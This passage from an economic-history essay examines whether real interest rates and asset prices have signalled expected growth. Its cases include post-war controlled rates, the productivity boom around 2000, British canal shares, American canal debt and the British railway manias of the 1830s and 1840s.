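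These regressions test whether rates respond to forecasts, but the forecasts themselves might be poor. So Chow and colleagues also plotted yields on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada against growth over the following ten, fifteen or twenty years. Higher yields came before faster growth. They warn against taking the pattern literally, but doing so would give a forecast of 2.6% annual growth over the next decade for the United States, where the real yield was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and 0.7% for Britain, where it was −0.2%.

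All these figures come from the November 2023 version, in which a test of causation was still in progress. The test was to use announcements of valuable patents as news about growth that was unrelated to interest rates. In a later version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025), the economists conclude that higher growth expectations cause higher long-term real rates. Andrews and Farboodi, who cite a June 2026 version, describe its cross-country results as positive correlations between real rates and both expected and realised growth.

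### Why the results differ

The long series includes bonds that carried a risk of default, as consols did during the wars with France. Chow and colleagues suspect that real interest rates have fallen since the Middle Ages partly because this risk fell. If that explains most of the decline, the series has no bearing on whether growth raises safe rates. Rogoff and colleagues removed forced loans from the data but did not subtract a default premium, and for most of the period nobody could estimate one.

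The estimates of expected inflation are another weakness of the long series. Rogoff and colleagues tried two other ways of estimating it and still found rates moving around a stable trend, so the trend itself seems fairly reliable. But a formula based on past prices misjudges expected inflation when people have reason to expect a change, as British lenders may have had in 1815.

The length of the loan also matters. Lunsford and West used short-term rates, which central banks adjust to manage the economy. When a central bank raises rates too far, growth slows, so high rates coincide with low growth for reasons unrelated to investors' foresight. Ten-year averages remove much of this effect, though perhaps not all if a central bank errs in the same direction for years.

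The modern evidence, by contrast, comes from good bonds but covers too few years. British inflation-linked yields go back to 1985 in this data, which gives 28 starting dates for ten-year growth but fewer than four separate decades. At the twenty-year horizon, the United States has only four starting dates, 1999 to 2002, and any two of these periods share at least seventeen years. Growth and real rates both drifted downwards over these decades, and any two series that drift downwards will be correlated.

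Slower growth may have been one cause of the fall in rates. Obstfeld lists lower productivity growth among the causes, along with ageing populations, corporate market power and demand for safe assets, and Davis, Fuenzalida and colleagues estimate long-run real rates that move with growth, as theory predicts. Rogoff and colleagues reply, in effect, that the recent positive correlation is an exception in seven centuries of data. Both views are hard to test with a single downward drift. This is less of a problem for the regressions on changes, because a steady drift affects only their constant term. They are therefore the best evidence that the Ramsey mechanism exists.

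Chow and colleagues' finding that expected growth raises real rates is compatible with Rogoff and colleagues' finding that growth explains almost nothing about the long-run path of rates. With a coefficient of 0.53, the two-point rise in growth per person since 1500–1800 would have raised the real rate by about one point, while the trend lowered it by more than five points over the same period.

### The main accelerations and the slowdown after 1973

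A large enough acceleration should still stand out, and the table below lists the candidates. Most of the growth figures are the economist Angus Maddison's estimates of output per person. The earlier period is 1820–70 for the first row, 1870–1913 for the 1920s, and 1913–50 for the post-war booms in Europe and Asia. The real rates are rounded figures based on bond yields and consumer prices.

| Episode | Growth per person, before and during | Predicted change in real rate, in points (θ = 1; θ = 0.53) | Observed real rate | What blocked or blurred the signal |
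|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1870–1914 | 1.3% → 1.8% | +0.5; +0.3 | Realised: about 8% on railway bonds bought in 1870, 1–2% on those bought in 1900 | Falling and then rising prices under the gold standard |
| United States, 1920s | 1.8% → 2.0–2.4% | +0.2 to +0.6; +0.1 to +0.3 | Realised: about 4%, drifting down | Collapse of prices in 1920–21, then falling government debt |
| Western Europe, 1950–73 | 0.8% → 4.1% | +3.3; +1.7 | Realised: 0–2% in Britain and France, about 4% in West Germany | Controls on interest rates and capital |
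| Japan, 1950–73 | 0.9% → 8.1% | +7.2; +3.8 | Realised: 1–2% on government bonds, 1966–72 | Controlled rates; no new long-term government bonds before 1966 |
| Western Europe after 1973 | 4.1% → 1.8% | −2.3; −1.2 | Realised: negative in Britain and Italy in the 1970s, 4–5% in much of the region in the late 1980s | Surprise inflation, then tight monetary policy |
| Japan after 1973 | 8.1% → 2.3% | −5.8; −3.1 | Realised: negative in 1974, about 4% in the 1980s | The same, plus the gradual end of controls |
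| United States, 1995–2004 | 1.8% → 2.3% | +0.5; +0.3 | Expected: 3.4% in 1997, 4.3% in January 2000, about 2% in 2004 | A thin new market, recession, foreign saving |
| South Korea and Taiwan, 1950–98 | about 0% → about 6% | +6; +3 | No free market rate for most of the period | Rationed credit and capital controls |

American growth before the First World War is a poor test, because the predicted change in real rates is half a percentage point and the uncertainty about inflation is several times that. Yields on good railway bonds fell from over 6% in 1870 to a little over 3% in 1900, while the country was industrialising, but prices were also falling for most of that time. The United States had left the gold standard in the Civil War and returned to it in 1879. Investors who trusted its promise to return had reason to expect lower prices, so the real rate they expected in 1870 was higher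 than the yield. After 1896, new gold discoveries pushed prices up, which few lenders can have foreseen in time. The economist Irving Fisher, who studied this period closely, thought that lenders adjusted slowly and incompletely to changes in the price level.

Prices were almost flat from 1922 to the end of the decade, so expected and realised real interest rates were probably close. The yield on long-term government bonds fell from 4.3% in 1922 to 3.6% in 1929, despite the boom. But growth per person, measured from 1919, was barely faster than before the war, so the Ramsey rule gives no reason to expect much of a rise in real rates.

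### Controlled rates after 1945

Growth in the rich countries accelerated more in 1950–73 than in any other period. Part of this was recovery from the two world wars and the depression of 1913–50, but European growth was also nearly three percentage points faster than in 1870–1913. The period would have been an excellent test of the bond market if governments had not largely shut the market down.

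Governments came out of the Second World War with huge debts and wanted to borrow cheaply. They capped interest rates, made or encouraged banks and insurers to hold government bonds, and stopped savers from taking money abroad. Economists call this financial repression. In the United States, the Federal Reserve bought bonds to keep long-term yields at or below 2.5% until 1951. Carmen Reinhart and Belen Sbrancia calculated that real interest rates in advanced economies were negative about half the time between 1945 and 1980.

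Those are realised rates, and financial repression explains only part of them. In 1946, the British government sold a 2½% stock with no fixed repayment date at £100. By 1970, comparable stock yielded about 9%, which implies a price below £30. Controls helped the government sell the stock at such a low yield, so they lowered the expected real rate, but the price fell mostly because of inflation that buyers had not expected. Nearly all of the rise in yields from 2½% to 9% was compensation for inflation, so it does not show that investors gradually recognised faster growth.

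Japan controlled interest rates more than most countries. The government regulated bank lending rates and followed a balanced-budget policy that kept it from issuing long-term bonds between 1949 and 1965, so there was no government bond yield for most of Japan's economic miracle. When it did start to issue bonds, it placed them with a group of banks that had little choice about the price. West Germany freed its capital markets sooner than its neighbours, and it had both fast growth and the highest real rates of the large European countries, as the Ramsey rule would suggest. But Germany's currency reform of 1948 had also wiped out most savings, and people with little wealth left may demand higher interest to lend it.

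If capital controls kept Japanese savers from investing abroad and Japanese firms from borrowing there, Japan's interest rate should have depended on Japan's growth alone, and faster growth should have raised it more than it would have in an open economy. Capital controls should therefore make interest rates a clearer signal of growth, unless the government also caps them. Japan did cap them, and its banks rationed credit much as Hoare's Bank had in London two centuries earlier.

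South Korea is a rare case in which interest rates outside such a cap are known. In 1965, the government doubled the top rate on bank deposits from 15% to 30%, well above inflation, and deposits grew rapidly. In the 1970s it went back to lending to favoured industries at rates below inflation. Firms that didn't get these loans borrowed from private moneylenders in the curb market, often at more than 40% a year. In August 1972 the government froze the curb loans by decree and cut the interest on them to about 16%. Even after inflation, the old curb rates were far higher than the Ramsey rule would require for 6% growth. They included a large premium for the risk of default and of such a decree, so they can't confirm the rule, but they show that low official rates were a poor guide to what borrowers would have paid.

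### The slowdown after 1973

Growth slowed across the rich world after 1973, and real interest rates should have fallen with it. Realised rates fell at first, to well below zero in several countries, because the oil shocks caused inflation that bondholders had not foreseen. Then, in the early 1980s, they rose to their highest levels of the century while growth was still slow. This was partly because bondholders had overestimated inflation, as the American bonds of 1981 show. But the real rate they expected that year was also high, at 6% or 7%.

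Central banks had raised short-term rates to bring inflation down. This should normally have little effect on ten-year bonds, since investors know that tight policy will end. *Leaning Against Inflation Experiences* (Nagel 2026) proposes a reason why the effect was larger. In Nagel's model, people base their expectations of inflation on what they have lived through, and they do not anticipate that inflation and short-term rates will come back down. Long-term real rates then move about as much as short-term ones and can stay away from their normal level for many years. If that is right, expected real rates in the 1980s were high for a decade for reasons other than expected growth.

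### The American productivity boom around 2000

Growth accelerated as computers and the internet spread, and this time investors could trade an inflation-linked bond. American output per hour grew by 3.6% a year for about eight years from the mid-1990s, compared with 1.7% before (Klein 2026, *AI, Productivity, and Rates*). Growth per person, which is closer to what the Ramsey rule requires, rose by only about half a percentage point.

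Ten-year inflation-linked Treasury bonds yielded 3.4% when the government first sold them in January 1997 and 4.3% in January 2000. This rise of 0.9 points is in the range that the Ramsey rule would predict for an acceleration of this kind. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, by the investment firm PIMCO, reports that some central bankers now use the period as a precedent for AI, but PIMCO doubts that the evidence supports them.

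Three facts count against reading the yield of 4.3% as a growth forecast. Few investors traded the new bonds at first, and buyers probably demanded extra yield because the bonds were hard to sell. Real rates also did not rise across countries. British inflation-linked yields fell by more than a point between the mid-1990s and 2000, partly because new rules encouraged pension funds to buy these bonds. Finally, American yields dropped to about 2% by 2004, when output per hour was still growing quickly. A recession, cuts in interest rates and large inflows of savings from abroad all helped to lower them. An investor who inferred the growth rate from bond yields would have concluded in 2003 that the boom was over, a year or two before it ended.

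The rise in real rates since 2020 has been just as hard to interpret, even though economists now have far better data. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, study the long-run real rate in the United States, which most estimates put about one percentage point higher than in 2020. They added up the movements in four daily estimates of this rate over three-day windows around different kinds of news. News about government budgets accounted for roughly a fifth of the increase. The estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points around releases of new AI models and drifted slightly down around Federal Reserve meetings. They conclude that the rise is a puzzle.

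## Canal shares in Britain and canal debt in the United States

Interest rates respond to everything that affects growth, so they reveal little about what investors thought of any one invention. Share prices can reveal more if the public can buy the shares, but most of the new industries of the eighteenth century did not offer shares to the public. Richard Arkwright's cotton mills and the steam-engine business of Matthew Boulton and James Watt were private partnerships. Outsiders could join only by invitation, and they became liable for the firm's debts if they did.

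Canals were the exception because each had its own Act of Parliament, which the builders needed anyway to force landowners along the route to sell. Hudson (2001), in *Attitudes to Investment Risk Amongst West Midland Canal and Railway Company Investors*, counts canal companies among the first private businesses to attract large numbers of investors with no local interest in the project. These investors wanted dividends, but the manufacturers who also bought shares often wanted cheap transport, and some tried to limit dividends to keep tolls low. A canal that paid low dividends could therefore still satisfy some of its owners.

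### The boom of the early 1790s

The third Duke of Bridgewater's canal, which showed the value of building others, had no public shareholders. The duke went heavily into debt to dig it from his coal mines at Worsley to Manchester, and it opened in 1761. The price of coal halved and the duke's profits soared, according to Narron and Skeie's short history of the canal boom for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. A horse could pull one ton by road and thirty or more on water. Even so, promoters started only about twenty-five new canals in the next thirty years.

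The number of canals Parliament approved each year then rose from one in 1790 to six in 1791, seven in 1792 and twenty-one in 1793. The capital it authorised each year rose from £90,000 to £2.8 million over the same period. According to Hudson, investors had put £2 million to £3 million into canals by 1790, and Parliament approved another £10 million between 1788 and 1796.

The promoters of the Grand Junction Canal, which was to link London with the Midlands, accepted subscriptions only from people present at the church in Stony Stratford, who could then resell their shares. In October 1792 the price rose from £100 to £472.75, which is the face value plus a premium of 355 guineas. Parliament did not authorize the canal until the following year. France declared war in February 1793, a financial crisis followed, and by 1795 the price was back to about £100. Price records for the boom are poor,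 but Global Financial Data's *Finance and Transports in Britain in the 1800s* reports that shares in many of the larger canals also quadrupled and then fell back to par.

To justify a price of £472.75, a Grand Junction share had to pay about £42 a year for ever once the canal was finished, assuming the buyer wanted 5% a year and building took twelve years, as it did. If building had taken only five years, £30 a year would have been enough. The Grand Junction actually paid an average of £9.50 a year between 1811 and 1845. Three older canals in the Midlands did pay around £40 a year on each £100, however, so the price made sense if the Grand Junction was going to be one of the best canals in the country. Buyers already had examples of such success. Forging Modernity, a book on Britain's industrialisation, reports that the Birmingham Canal's £140 shares were selling for £900 in 1792.

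The war was bad luck and made the canal slower and more expensive to build, but peace would hardly have quadrupled the dividend. Discounted at 5% to October 1792, the dividends from 1811 to 1832 plus the share's price at the end of that period were worth only about £77. Any earlier payments by the company would add a little to this.

Investors made the opposite mistake with canals that already worked, pricing their shares too low. By 1828 an eighth of an original Birmingham share sold for £300, so a whole share was worth £2,400, and it had also paid large dividends for thirty-six years. The Loughborough Canal, nine miles long with only 70 shares, is a more extreme case. Taylor's *The Loughborough Canal and the Greatest 70 Shares in History* reports that its shares cost a little over £300 each in 1792 and paid dividends of £110 each in 1818 and £200 in 1824.

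### Which canals paid

Hudson compiled dividend figures for eleven canals in and around the West Midlands from the London price lists. The table lists the canals by the date of their Acts and shows dividends as a percentage of the shares' face value.

| Canal | Year of Act | Share capital in 1834 | Average dividend, 1811–45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staffordshire and Worcestershire | 1766 | £98,000 | 38.3% |
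| Birmingham | 1768 | £70,000 | 41.6% |
| Coventry | 1768 | £50,000 | 40.3% |
| Stourbridge | 1776 | £43,500 | 12.1% |
| Dudley | 1776 | £206,000 | 3.1% |
| Worcester and Birmingham | 1791 | £470,400 | 2.0% |
| Grand Junction | 1793 | £1,150,000 | 9.5% |
| Warwick and Birmingham | 1793 | £125,000 | 12.2% |
| Stratford-upon-Avon | 1793 | £289,936 | 0.9% |
| Warwick and Napton | 1794 | £107,800 | 11.0% |
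| Birmingham and Liverpool Junction | 1826 | £400,000 | 0.3% |

The canals in this table paid an average of 15.6%, but about 8.2% when weighted by capital, because the highest-paying canals were small. The three from the 1760s had 7% of the capital and paid 35% of the dividends. The five from the 1790s paid 6.9% on their combined capital, but this overstates their shareholders' return, since they had waited years for any income. If these canals had paid nothing before 1811 and 6.9% for ever after, someone who invested in 1793 would have earned between 3½% and 4% a year, roughly what consols offered. That estimate could be too low, because some paid dividends before 1811, or too high, because none kept paying 6.9% for ever.

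Even these percentages overstate what shareholders earned on their money. Arnold and McCartney (2011), in *‘Veritable gold mines before the arrival of railway competition’*, found that the accounts of major English canals understated how much shareholders had invested, so dividend rates were not a reliable guide to returns. The Midlands also suited canals because the region was rich in coal and iron. In the farming south, the Kennet and Avon never paid more than 3¾% and the Basingstoke Canal never paid a dividend, according to Tring Local History's *The Grand Junction Canal*.

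Early projects did better mainly because they took the best routes, short ones between coalfields and towns that needed coal. Later promoters got routes that were longer, steeper or had less traffic, and many had to build at wartime prices. The older companies also charged them for access. In 1791 the Loughborough company agreed not to oppose a canal to Leicester in return for £3,000 a year, or £43 for each of its 70 shares. The Oxford Canal collected a quarter of a million pounds over twenty years from a special toll on goods passing to and from a newer neighbouring canal. New canals therefore raised the profits of old ones, and investors who used those profits to predict what the next canal would earn were likely to be disappointed.

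### Canal shares before the railways arrived

By the 1820s canals were an established technology, so their shares test a different kind of foresight. Britain had about 4,100 miles of inland waterway by 1830, up from 1,400 in 1760, according to UK Parliament figures. *British Canals* (Pratt, 1906) gives share prices from December 1824, when investors reportedly thought Loughborough canal shares as safe as consols (British government bonds). A Loughborough share cost £4,600 and paid £197, a yield of 4.3%. A Grand Junction share cost £290 and paid £10, a yield of 3.4%, hardly more than consols.

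Some people already saw that railways threatened canals. In 1825 a writer in the *Quarterly Review* advised certain canal companies to move their money into railways. The Liverpool and Manchester Railway, the first to compete directly with canals, opened in 1830. Parliament authorised the London and Birmingham Railway, which ran close to the Grand Junction Canal for much of its length, in 1833, and the whole line was open by September 1838.

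The second column below is Hudson's index of the dividend yield on the eleven canals. The third comes from *Rule Britannia! British Stock Market Returns, 1825–1870* (Acheson, Hickson and colleagues, 2009). The fourth, calculated from that paper's figures, compares canals with insurance companies, an established industry that railways did not threaten.

| Year | Dividend yield on canal shares | Canals as a share of London stock market value | Value of canal shares per £1 of insurance shares |
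|---|---|---|---|
| 1825 | 3.5% | 51% | £2.92 |
| 1830 | 4.1% | 41% | £2.05 |
| 1833 | 5.2% | 39% | £1.91 |
| 1836 | 4.8% | 27% | £1.69 |
| 1838 | 5.1% | 23% | £1.65 |
| 1840 | 5.7% | 19% | £1.50 |
| 1842 | 7.4% | 17% | £1.43 |
| 1845 | 5.6% | 8% | £1.01 |

Canals' share of the market is the least useful of these measures, because part of its fall came from new railways and banks selling shares. The yield is more informative. It rose by half between 1825 and 1833, and most of the rise must have come from falling prices, since dividends were holding up. Seven of the eleven canals paid more in 1831–35 than in 1821–25, and only three paid less. In 1832 the Grand Junction's shares traded between £224 and £232.50, about a fifth below their price in 1824, although the dividend had risen to around £12. Its dividends did not drop sharply until the early 1840s, well after its share price had fallen.

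Income is a better measure than traffic to compare with canal share prices, because canals often kept their traffic by charging less. Companies facing a railway typically cut their tolls by 30% to 50%, and tonnage often rose while receipts fell.

Besides fear of railways, these prices reflected a boom in shares of all kinds in 1824 and a crash in 1825. In Global Financial Data's indices, transport shares, then mostly canals, fell by 36% between October 1824 and November 1831, but the whole market fell by 29% from its peak in April 1824, and transport shares had risen further before they fell. Canal yields had also jumped before for reasons unrelated to railways, reaching 5.9% in the slump of 1817. That jump lasted a year, whereas yields stayed above 4.4% in every year from 1831. Canals also lost 30% of their value relative to insurance companies between 1825 and 1830. Investors were probably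 marking canals down for railway competition by about 1830, though nobody can cleanly separate this from the aftermath of the crash.

The prices are rough. The London list quoted Coventry Canal shares at £730 throughout 1832, presumably because nobody traded them. Hudson compared the list with the Stourbridge company's record of sales and found that the London prices lagged by about a year. If other canals' quotations were equally stale, investors had reacted even earlier than the table suggests.

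Investors did not mark canal shares down far enough. At the end of 1832, a Grand Junction share sold for about £228. A buyer who knew its dividends up to 1845, and assumed that the 1841–45 rate would last forever, would have valued it at £174 with a discount rate of 5%, or £211 with a rate of 4%. The Loughborough's shareholders anticipated more of their loss. In 1836 a member of Parliament put the price at about £1,250 and the dividend at £90 to £100, so the price had fallen by almost three quarters since 1824 while the dividend had only halved. Investors expected further declines, and by the 1860s the share paid £20 and sold for £210.

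Some canal owners escaped railway competition by selling to railway companies. Railway companies needed Acts of Parliament, as canal companies had, and canal companies could obstruct those Acts until the railways paid them. Railways took over many canals between 1845 and 1847, during the railway mania, and one railway company guaranteed the Birmingham Canal's shareholders a 4% dividend.

### The Erie Canal and its imitators

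American canal investors mostly held bonds. New York State borrowed to build the Erie Canal, which it began in 1817 to connect the Hudson River with the Great Lakes. Nobody knew whether tolls would cover the interest, so the state set aside a tax on salt and a duty on auctions. In 1824 the two taxes raised $290,000 towards interest of $350,000. *Sovereign Debt and Repudiation* (Wallis, Sylla and Grinath, 2004) describes how tolls exceeded expectations even before the canal was finished in 1825. Lenders received their fixed interest and the state kept the surplus, which helped it abolish its property tax in 1826.

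The Erie Canal followed the Mohawk valley, the easiest way through the Appalachian mountains. Pennsylvania had no such valley, so the rival system it started in 1826 had to combine canals with railways to cross the mountains. The state set aside no taxes for the system, trusting that tolls would pay for it once it was complete. In 1835, when the work was completed, tolls were $684,000 before expenses, while interest was $1,169,000. The state borrowed to cover the difference and kept building.

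New York and Ohio allow a cleaner comparison, because each built good canals first and worse ones later. By 1833, Ohio's first two canals were earning more than the interest on their debt. In 1836 the state set out to serve the districts those canals had missed, and most of the new canals never made a profit. New York borrowed over $15 million between 1836 and 1841, largely to enlarge the Erie and add to the network, and the new projects were bad investments. The state narrowly avoided default in 1842 by stopping work and bringing back the property tax.

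State debts reached $198 million in 1841, and the states had taken on more than half of this since the start of 1837, the year of a major financial panic. In 1841 and 1842, eight states (Arkansas, Illinois, Indiana, Louisiana, Maryland, Michigan, Mississippi and Pennsylvania) and the Territory of Florida stopped paying. Arkansas, Florida, Louisiana, Michigan and Mississippi later repudiated some or all of their debt, meaning they denied owing it.

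Too much faith in the Erie's example explains many of the poor canals but not most of the defaults. A third of the debt had gone into banks, chiefly in the South. Wallis and colleagues also show that the north-western states had never counted on quick profits from tolls. Indiana's plan of 1836 expected only $120,000 from tolls in 1842, against interest of $420,000, and relied on property taxes for much of the rest. Land prices were soaring, and federal land sales were about to add millions of acres to the tax rolls. Then the assessed value of an acre fell from $8.23 in 1837 to $3.73 in 1842. Property taxes raised $393,000 that year, but interest had reached $500,000. If the assessed value had been $7.05 an acre, they would have raised $632,000 and Indiana could have paid. Like British canal investors in 1792, Indiana's lenders had expected a boom to continue, in this case a boom in land.

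The amount bondholders finally received depended more on politics than on how the canals performed. Pennsylvania's system never earned enough to cover its costs, yet the state introduced a property tax and resumed payment in 1845. Mississippi never paid any interest on its $5 million of Union Bank bonds, although the property tax it already collected could have covered it.

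## The British railway manias

Britain built more than half of its railway network in three bursts of investment, in the 1830s, 1840s and 1860s, and private investors paid for nearly all of it. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko has studied these manias for years. *The railway mania of the 1860s* (Odlyzko, 2022) estimates how much was invested, and the table below shows these sums alongside the track they paid for.

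| Mania | Money spent | Track added | Result for investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1830s | about £80 million | about 2,000 miles, including a few earlier lines | More than government bonds paid |
| 1840s | about £160 million | about 4,000 miles | Heavy losses on ordinary shares |
| 1860s | about £170 million | about 5,000 miles | Heavy losses, some of them on securities that had seemed safe |

Britain's annual output in the 1840s was between £460 million and £600 million, so that decade's railway mania absorbed roughly 30% of one year's output.

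### The mania that paid

Campbell and Turner (2012), in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, count fifty-nine new railways that Parliament authorised in the mid-1830s, with capital of about £36.4 million. Some of the other schemes were absurd. Harford (2025), in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, mentions promoters of sail-powered trains and of rocket locomotives that were supposed to reach several hundred miles an hour.

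Share prices collapsed in the crash of 1837, and shareholders spent the next few years paying for construction that cost more than the engineers had estimated. But the finished lines were busy. Campbell (2012), in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, finds that dividend-paying railways paid an average of over 6% of their shares' face value for nearly all of the 1830s, and over 7% by 1840. The Liverpool and Manchester paid 9% to 10% from 1835 onwards. By 1843 or 1844, investors who had bought in the mid-1830s and held on had done better than they would have with government bonds. Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, presents the episode as a counterexample to the rule that wild speculation ends badly for investors.

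The forecasts of demand had also been good. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, compares the 1836 estimates for six prominent railways with their results in 1843 and calls the accuracy astounding. By the end of the decade, the railways' critics looked foolish. The most prominent, Richard Cort, had published several pamphlets arguing that railways were financial failures that paid dividends out of their shareholders' own capital.

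### Part-paid shares

People bought shares in a new railway by instalments. They paid a deposit, usually 10% of the face value, and the company demanded the rest in stages, known as calls, during construction. In return, they received a scrip certificate, which entitled the holder to shares if Parliament approved the line. The law prohibited the sale of scrip, but an active market in it developed anyway. The original subscriber remained liable for the calls and, until the company was incorporated, for all its debts.

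Suppose a share has a face value of £20 and its holder has paid £2. Calls of £18 are still to come, so, ignoring interest, the scrip is worth the value of the finished share minus £18. If buyers expect the finished share to be worth £20, the scrip is worth £2. If they then raise their estimate to £22, the scrip is worth £4, so a 10% rise in the expected value of the finished share has doubled the holder's money. If they expect £18, the scrip is worth nothing, and below that the holder would pay to be rid of it. This leverage shrinks as the holder pays the calls. Once the holder has paid £12, the same £2 rise is a gain of only 17%.

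Someone with £200 could therefore subscribe for a hundred of these shares and owe another £1,800 over the next few years. Many who did this presumably hoped to sell before the calls arrived. Campbell (2013), in *Deriving the railway mania*, argues that small deposits amplified investors' returns and let promoters finance many schemes at once, and that the later calls pushed prices down. The lines Parliament approved in 1846 alone would cost £91 million at the price promoters typically promised in the 1840s, about £20,000 a mile, but a 10% deposit on them came to only £9 million.

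### The rise and fall of the 1840s

Good harvests from 1842 to 1844, low interest rates and growing traffic set off the next boom. Between 1843 and 1846, passenger receipts on the ten largest railways rose by 41% and goods receipts by 42%. Campbell's index of railways already operating in 1843 rose by 72% between January of that year and August 1845, while shares in large non-railway companies rose by 16%.

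New schemes followed the rise in share prices. Parliament approved 91 miles of railway in 1843, 805 in 1844, 2,700 in 1845, 4,538 in 1846 and 1,354 in 1847. Spending lagged, peaking in 1847 at about £44 million, not far below the whole national budget. By then share prices had been falling for two years. *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko 2012) cites the best-known index of railway shares, which fell 64%, from 167.9 in summer 1845 to 60.5 at the end of 1849. The table gives Odlyzko's figures for the railways themselves and adds revenue as a percentage of construction cost.

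| Year | Miles open | Yearly revenue per mile | Cost of building a mile | Revenue as a share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 | 2,240 | £3,280 | £35,700 | 9.2% |
| 1845 | 2,536 | £3,470 | £35,000 | 9.9% |
| 1846 | 3,142 | £3,300 | £31,800 | 10.4% |
| 1847 | 3,945 | £2,870 | £31,700 | 9.1% |
| 1848 | 5,127 | £2,560 | £34,200 | 7.5% |
| 1849 | 5,996 | £2,100 | £35,200 | 6.0% |
| 1850 | 6,621 | £2,080 | £35,200 | 5.9% |
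| 1851 | 6,890 | £2,220 | £35,100 | 6.3% |

These averages overstate how well the new lines did, because they include the old lines, whose revenue held up or even grew. Promoters had promised revenue of about £2,000 a mile, and many investors apparently hoped for £3,000. The new lines mostly earned between £1,000 and £1,500, and they cost 50% to 100% more than promised. If operating expenses were 37% of revenue (the proportion in one company's business plan), the promises implied a return of 6.3% on the money spent and the hopes implied 9.5%. On the same assumption, revenue of £1,250 a mile on a cost of £35,000 a mile gave an actual return of a little over 2%.

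That business plan belonged to three lines that merged in 1847 to form the East Anglian Railway. Their promoters told Parliament that 87 miles would cost £764,400 and bring in £93,074 a year. By the end of 1848 the company had spent £1,247,382 on 68 miles and had stopped building. Revenue in 1855 was still only £46,694.

Older companies suffered too, because nearly all of them had built branches or bought other lines. A committee of inquiry into the York and North Midland Railway found in 1849 that the company's lines authorised before the mania were yielding 7%, those authorised in 1845 0.6%, and those authorised in 1846 less than 0.1%. Charlotte Brontë owned shares in the company. Their original price was £50, and they had once reached £120 while paying 10% a year, but by the end of 1849 they had fallen to £20.

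The York and North Midland was also one of the companies run by George Hudson, the "Railway King", who turned out in 1849 to have falsified accounts and stolen from his shareholders. Odlyzko thinks that bad accounts hid the poor returns for a while but did not cause them, though popular histories often blame the whole disaster on fraud. The timing supports his view, since the scandal broke more than three years after prices had peaked. Construction costs also stayed high after the crash, when shareholders were watching much more closely.

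### What investors could have worked out

Until 1846, Parliament required promoters to estimate the revenue of each proposed line. Specialists called traffic takers counted the passengers and goods already moving along the route, then multiplied the figures to allow for the extra traffic a railway would create. The railway chairman Edward Watkin recalled one who counted the sheep at a Wiltshire town on its fair day, assumed the same number for every day of the year, and doubled or trebled the result for "development". On these figures, sheep alone would pay 15% on a proposed line from Manchester to Southampton.

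Even careful traffic takers studied one line at a time and did not account for competition between lines, so several companies could count on the same passengers. This mattered little in the 1830s, when most new lines had a route to themselves, but the problem grew as the network filled in. In 1846, while approving more track than ever before, Parliament stopped asking for traffic estimates.

Odlyzko's central claim is that investors had reliable figures that would have revealed the shortfall. The table above and the record of recent growth are enough for a rough calculation. Railways took in roughly £8 million in 1845. By the summer of 1846, Parliament had approved about 8,000 more miles in three sessions. For all of them to be built and earn the promised £2,000 a mile, the industry's annual receipts would have to reach about £24 million, or £32 million at the hoped-for £3,000 a mile. Reaching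 those totals by 1850 would require growth of at least 24% a year. In the boom years, receipts on the largest railways had grown by about 12% a year, even though those companies were adding track. At 12% growth, the industry's receipts would have been less than £15 million in 1850. They were actually about £13 million.

The same calculation makes the expectations of people who bought at the top of the market, in the summer of 1845, look more reasonable. Parliament had by then approved only about 3,500 miles in two sessions. If those lines had earned the promised revenue, the industry's receipts would have risen to about £15 million a year, a level they could almost have reached by 1850 if they had kept growing at 12% a year. But few people in 1845 thought building would stop there. *Charles Mackay’s own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012) reports that supporters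 and opponents alike mostly expected Britain to need 20,000 to 30,000 miles, and disagreed only about how fast to build them. Even 20,000 miles, at £2,000 of revenue per mile, would have required receipts of £40 million a year, or 7% to 9% of national output.

There were many warnings. *The Economist* published its first in April 1845, and *The Times* followed in July. Both publications asked where the money for so many railways would come from and whether other industries would go short of capital. An investor could share these concerns and still expect a good dividend. Odlyzko thinks the most influential critics misunderstood the danger and may even have encouraged more investment. James Morrison, a member of Parliament, and the science writer Dionysius Lardner, whom Odlyzko calls a "reticent Cassandra", were among the few who foresaw poor profits.

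Charles Mackay, whose *Extraordinary Popular Delusions and the Madness of Crowds* (1841) is still the most famous book on financial manias, did not recognise the railway mania while it was happening. In October 1845, as editor of a Glasgow newspaper, he told its readers that the South Sea scheme of 1720 had been the mania of a deluded people, whereas the foundation of railways was "broad and secure". The 1852 edition of his book mentioned the railway mania only in one footnote.

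Mackay and his readers had a recent precedent. The boom of the 1830s had looked like a bubble, and had even crashed, yet shareholders who ignored the critics and went on paying their calls had done well. They had also learned to forgive false estimates. A reviewer in 1841 congratulated the country on the result of the promoters' "mystification", since honest figures might have prevented most of the railways from being built at all. In the 1840s people applied these lessons to lines that served smaller places and often competed with each other. (Telecom investors would make a comparable mistake about internet traffic in the late 1990s.)

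### The case for the investors

Campbell reaches a more favourable verdict, using share prices instead of traffic. He collected weekly prices from the *Railway Times* for 1843 to 1850, with dividends for the railways already in operation at the start. For comparison he took the 22 largest companies outside the industry, mostly banks, insurers, canals and docks. For each of 417 weeks he then estimated an equation of this form:

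log(dividend ÷ price) = a + b × (later dividend growth) + c × (market risk) + d × (size) + e × (railway)

The last term equals e for a railway and zero for any other company. A clearly negative e means railway shares were more expensive than similar non-railway shares.

When Campbell leaves out later dividend growth, railways look overpriced in 80 weeks. At the peak in August 1845, the average railway yielded 3.15% and the average non-railway company 4.26%. But railway dividends were about to rise, and when Campbell includes actual growth over the next two years, the number of overpriced weeks drops to zero. When he includes six years of growth, it rises to 41. In a related test among railways, those with high prices relative to their dividends tended to raise their dividends more over the next two years, but the relationship reversed in the fourth and fifth years. Campbell calls this myopic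 rationality, meaning that investors valued railways sensibly given what they expected but could see only about two years ahead.

New railways had no dividends to compare, but their shares sold at much lower prices relative to invested capital than those of established, dividend-paying railways. So buyers distinguished between lines that were earning money and lines that existed only on paper.

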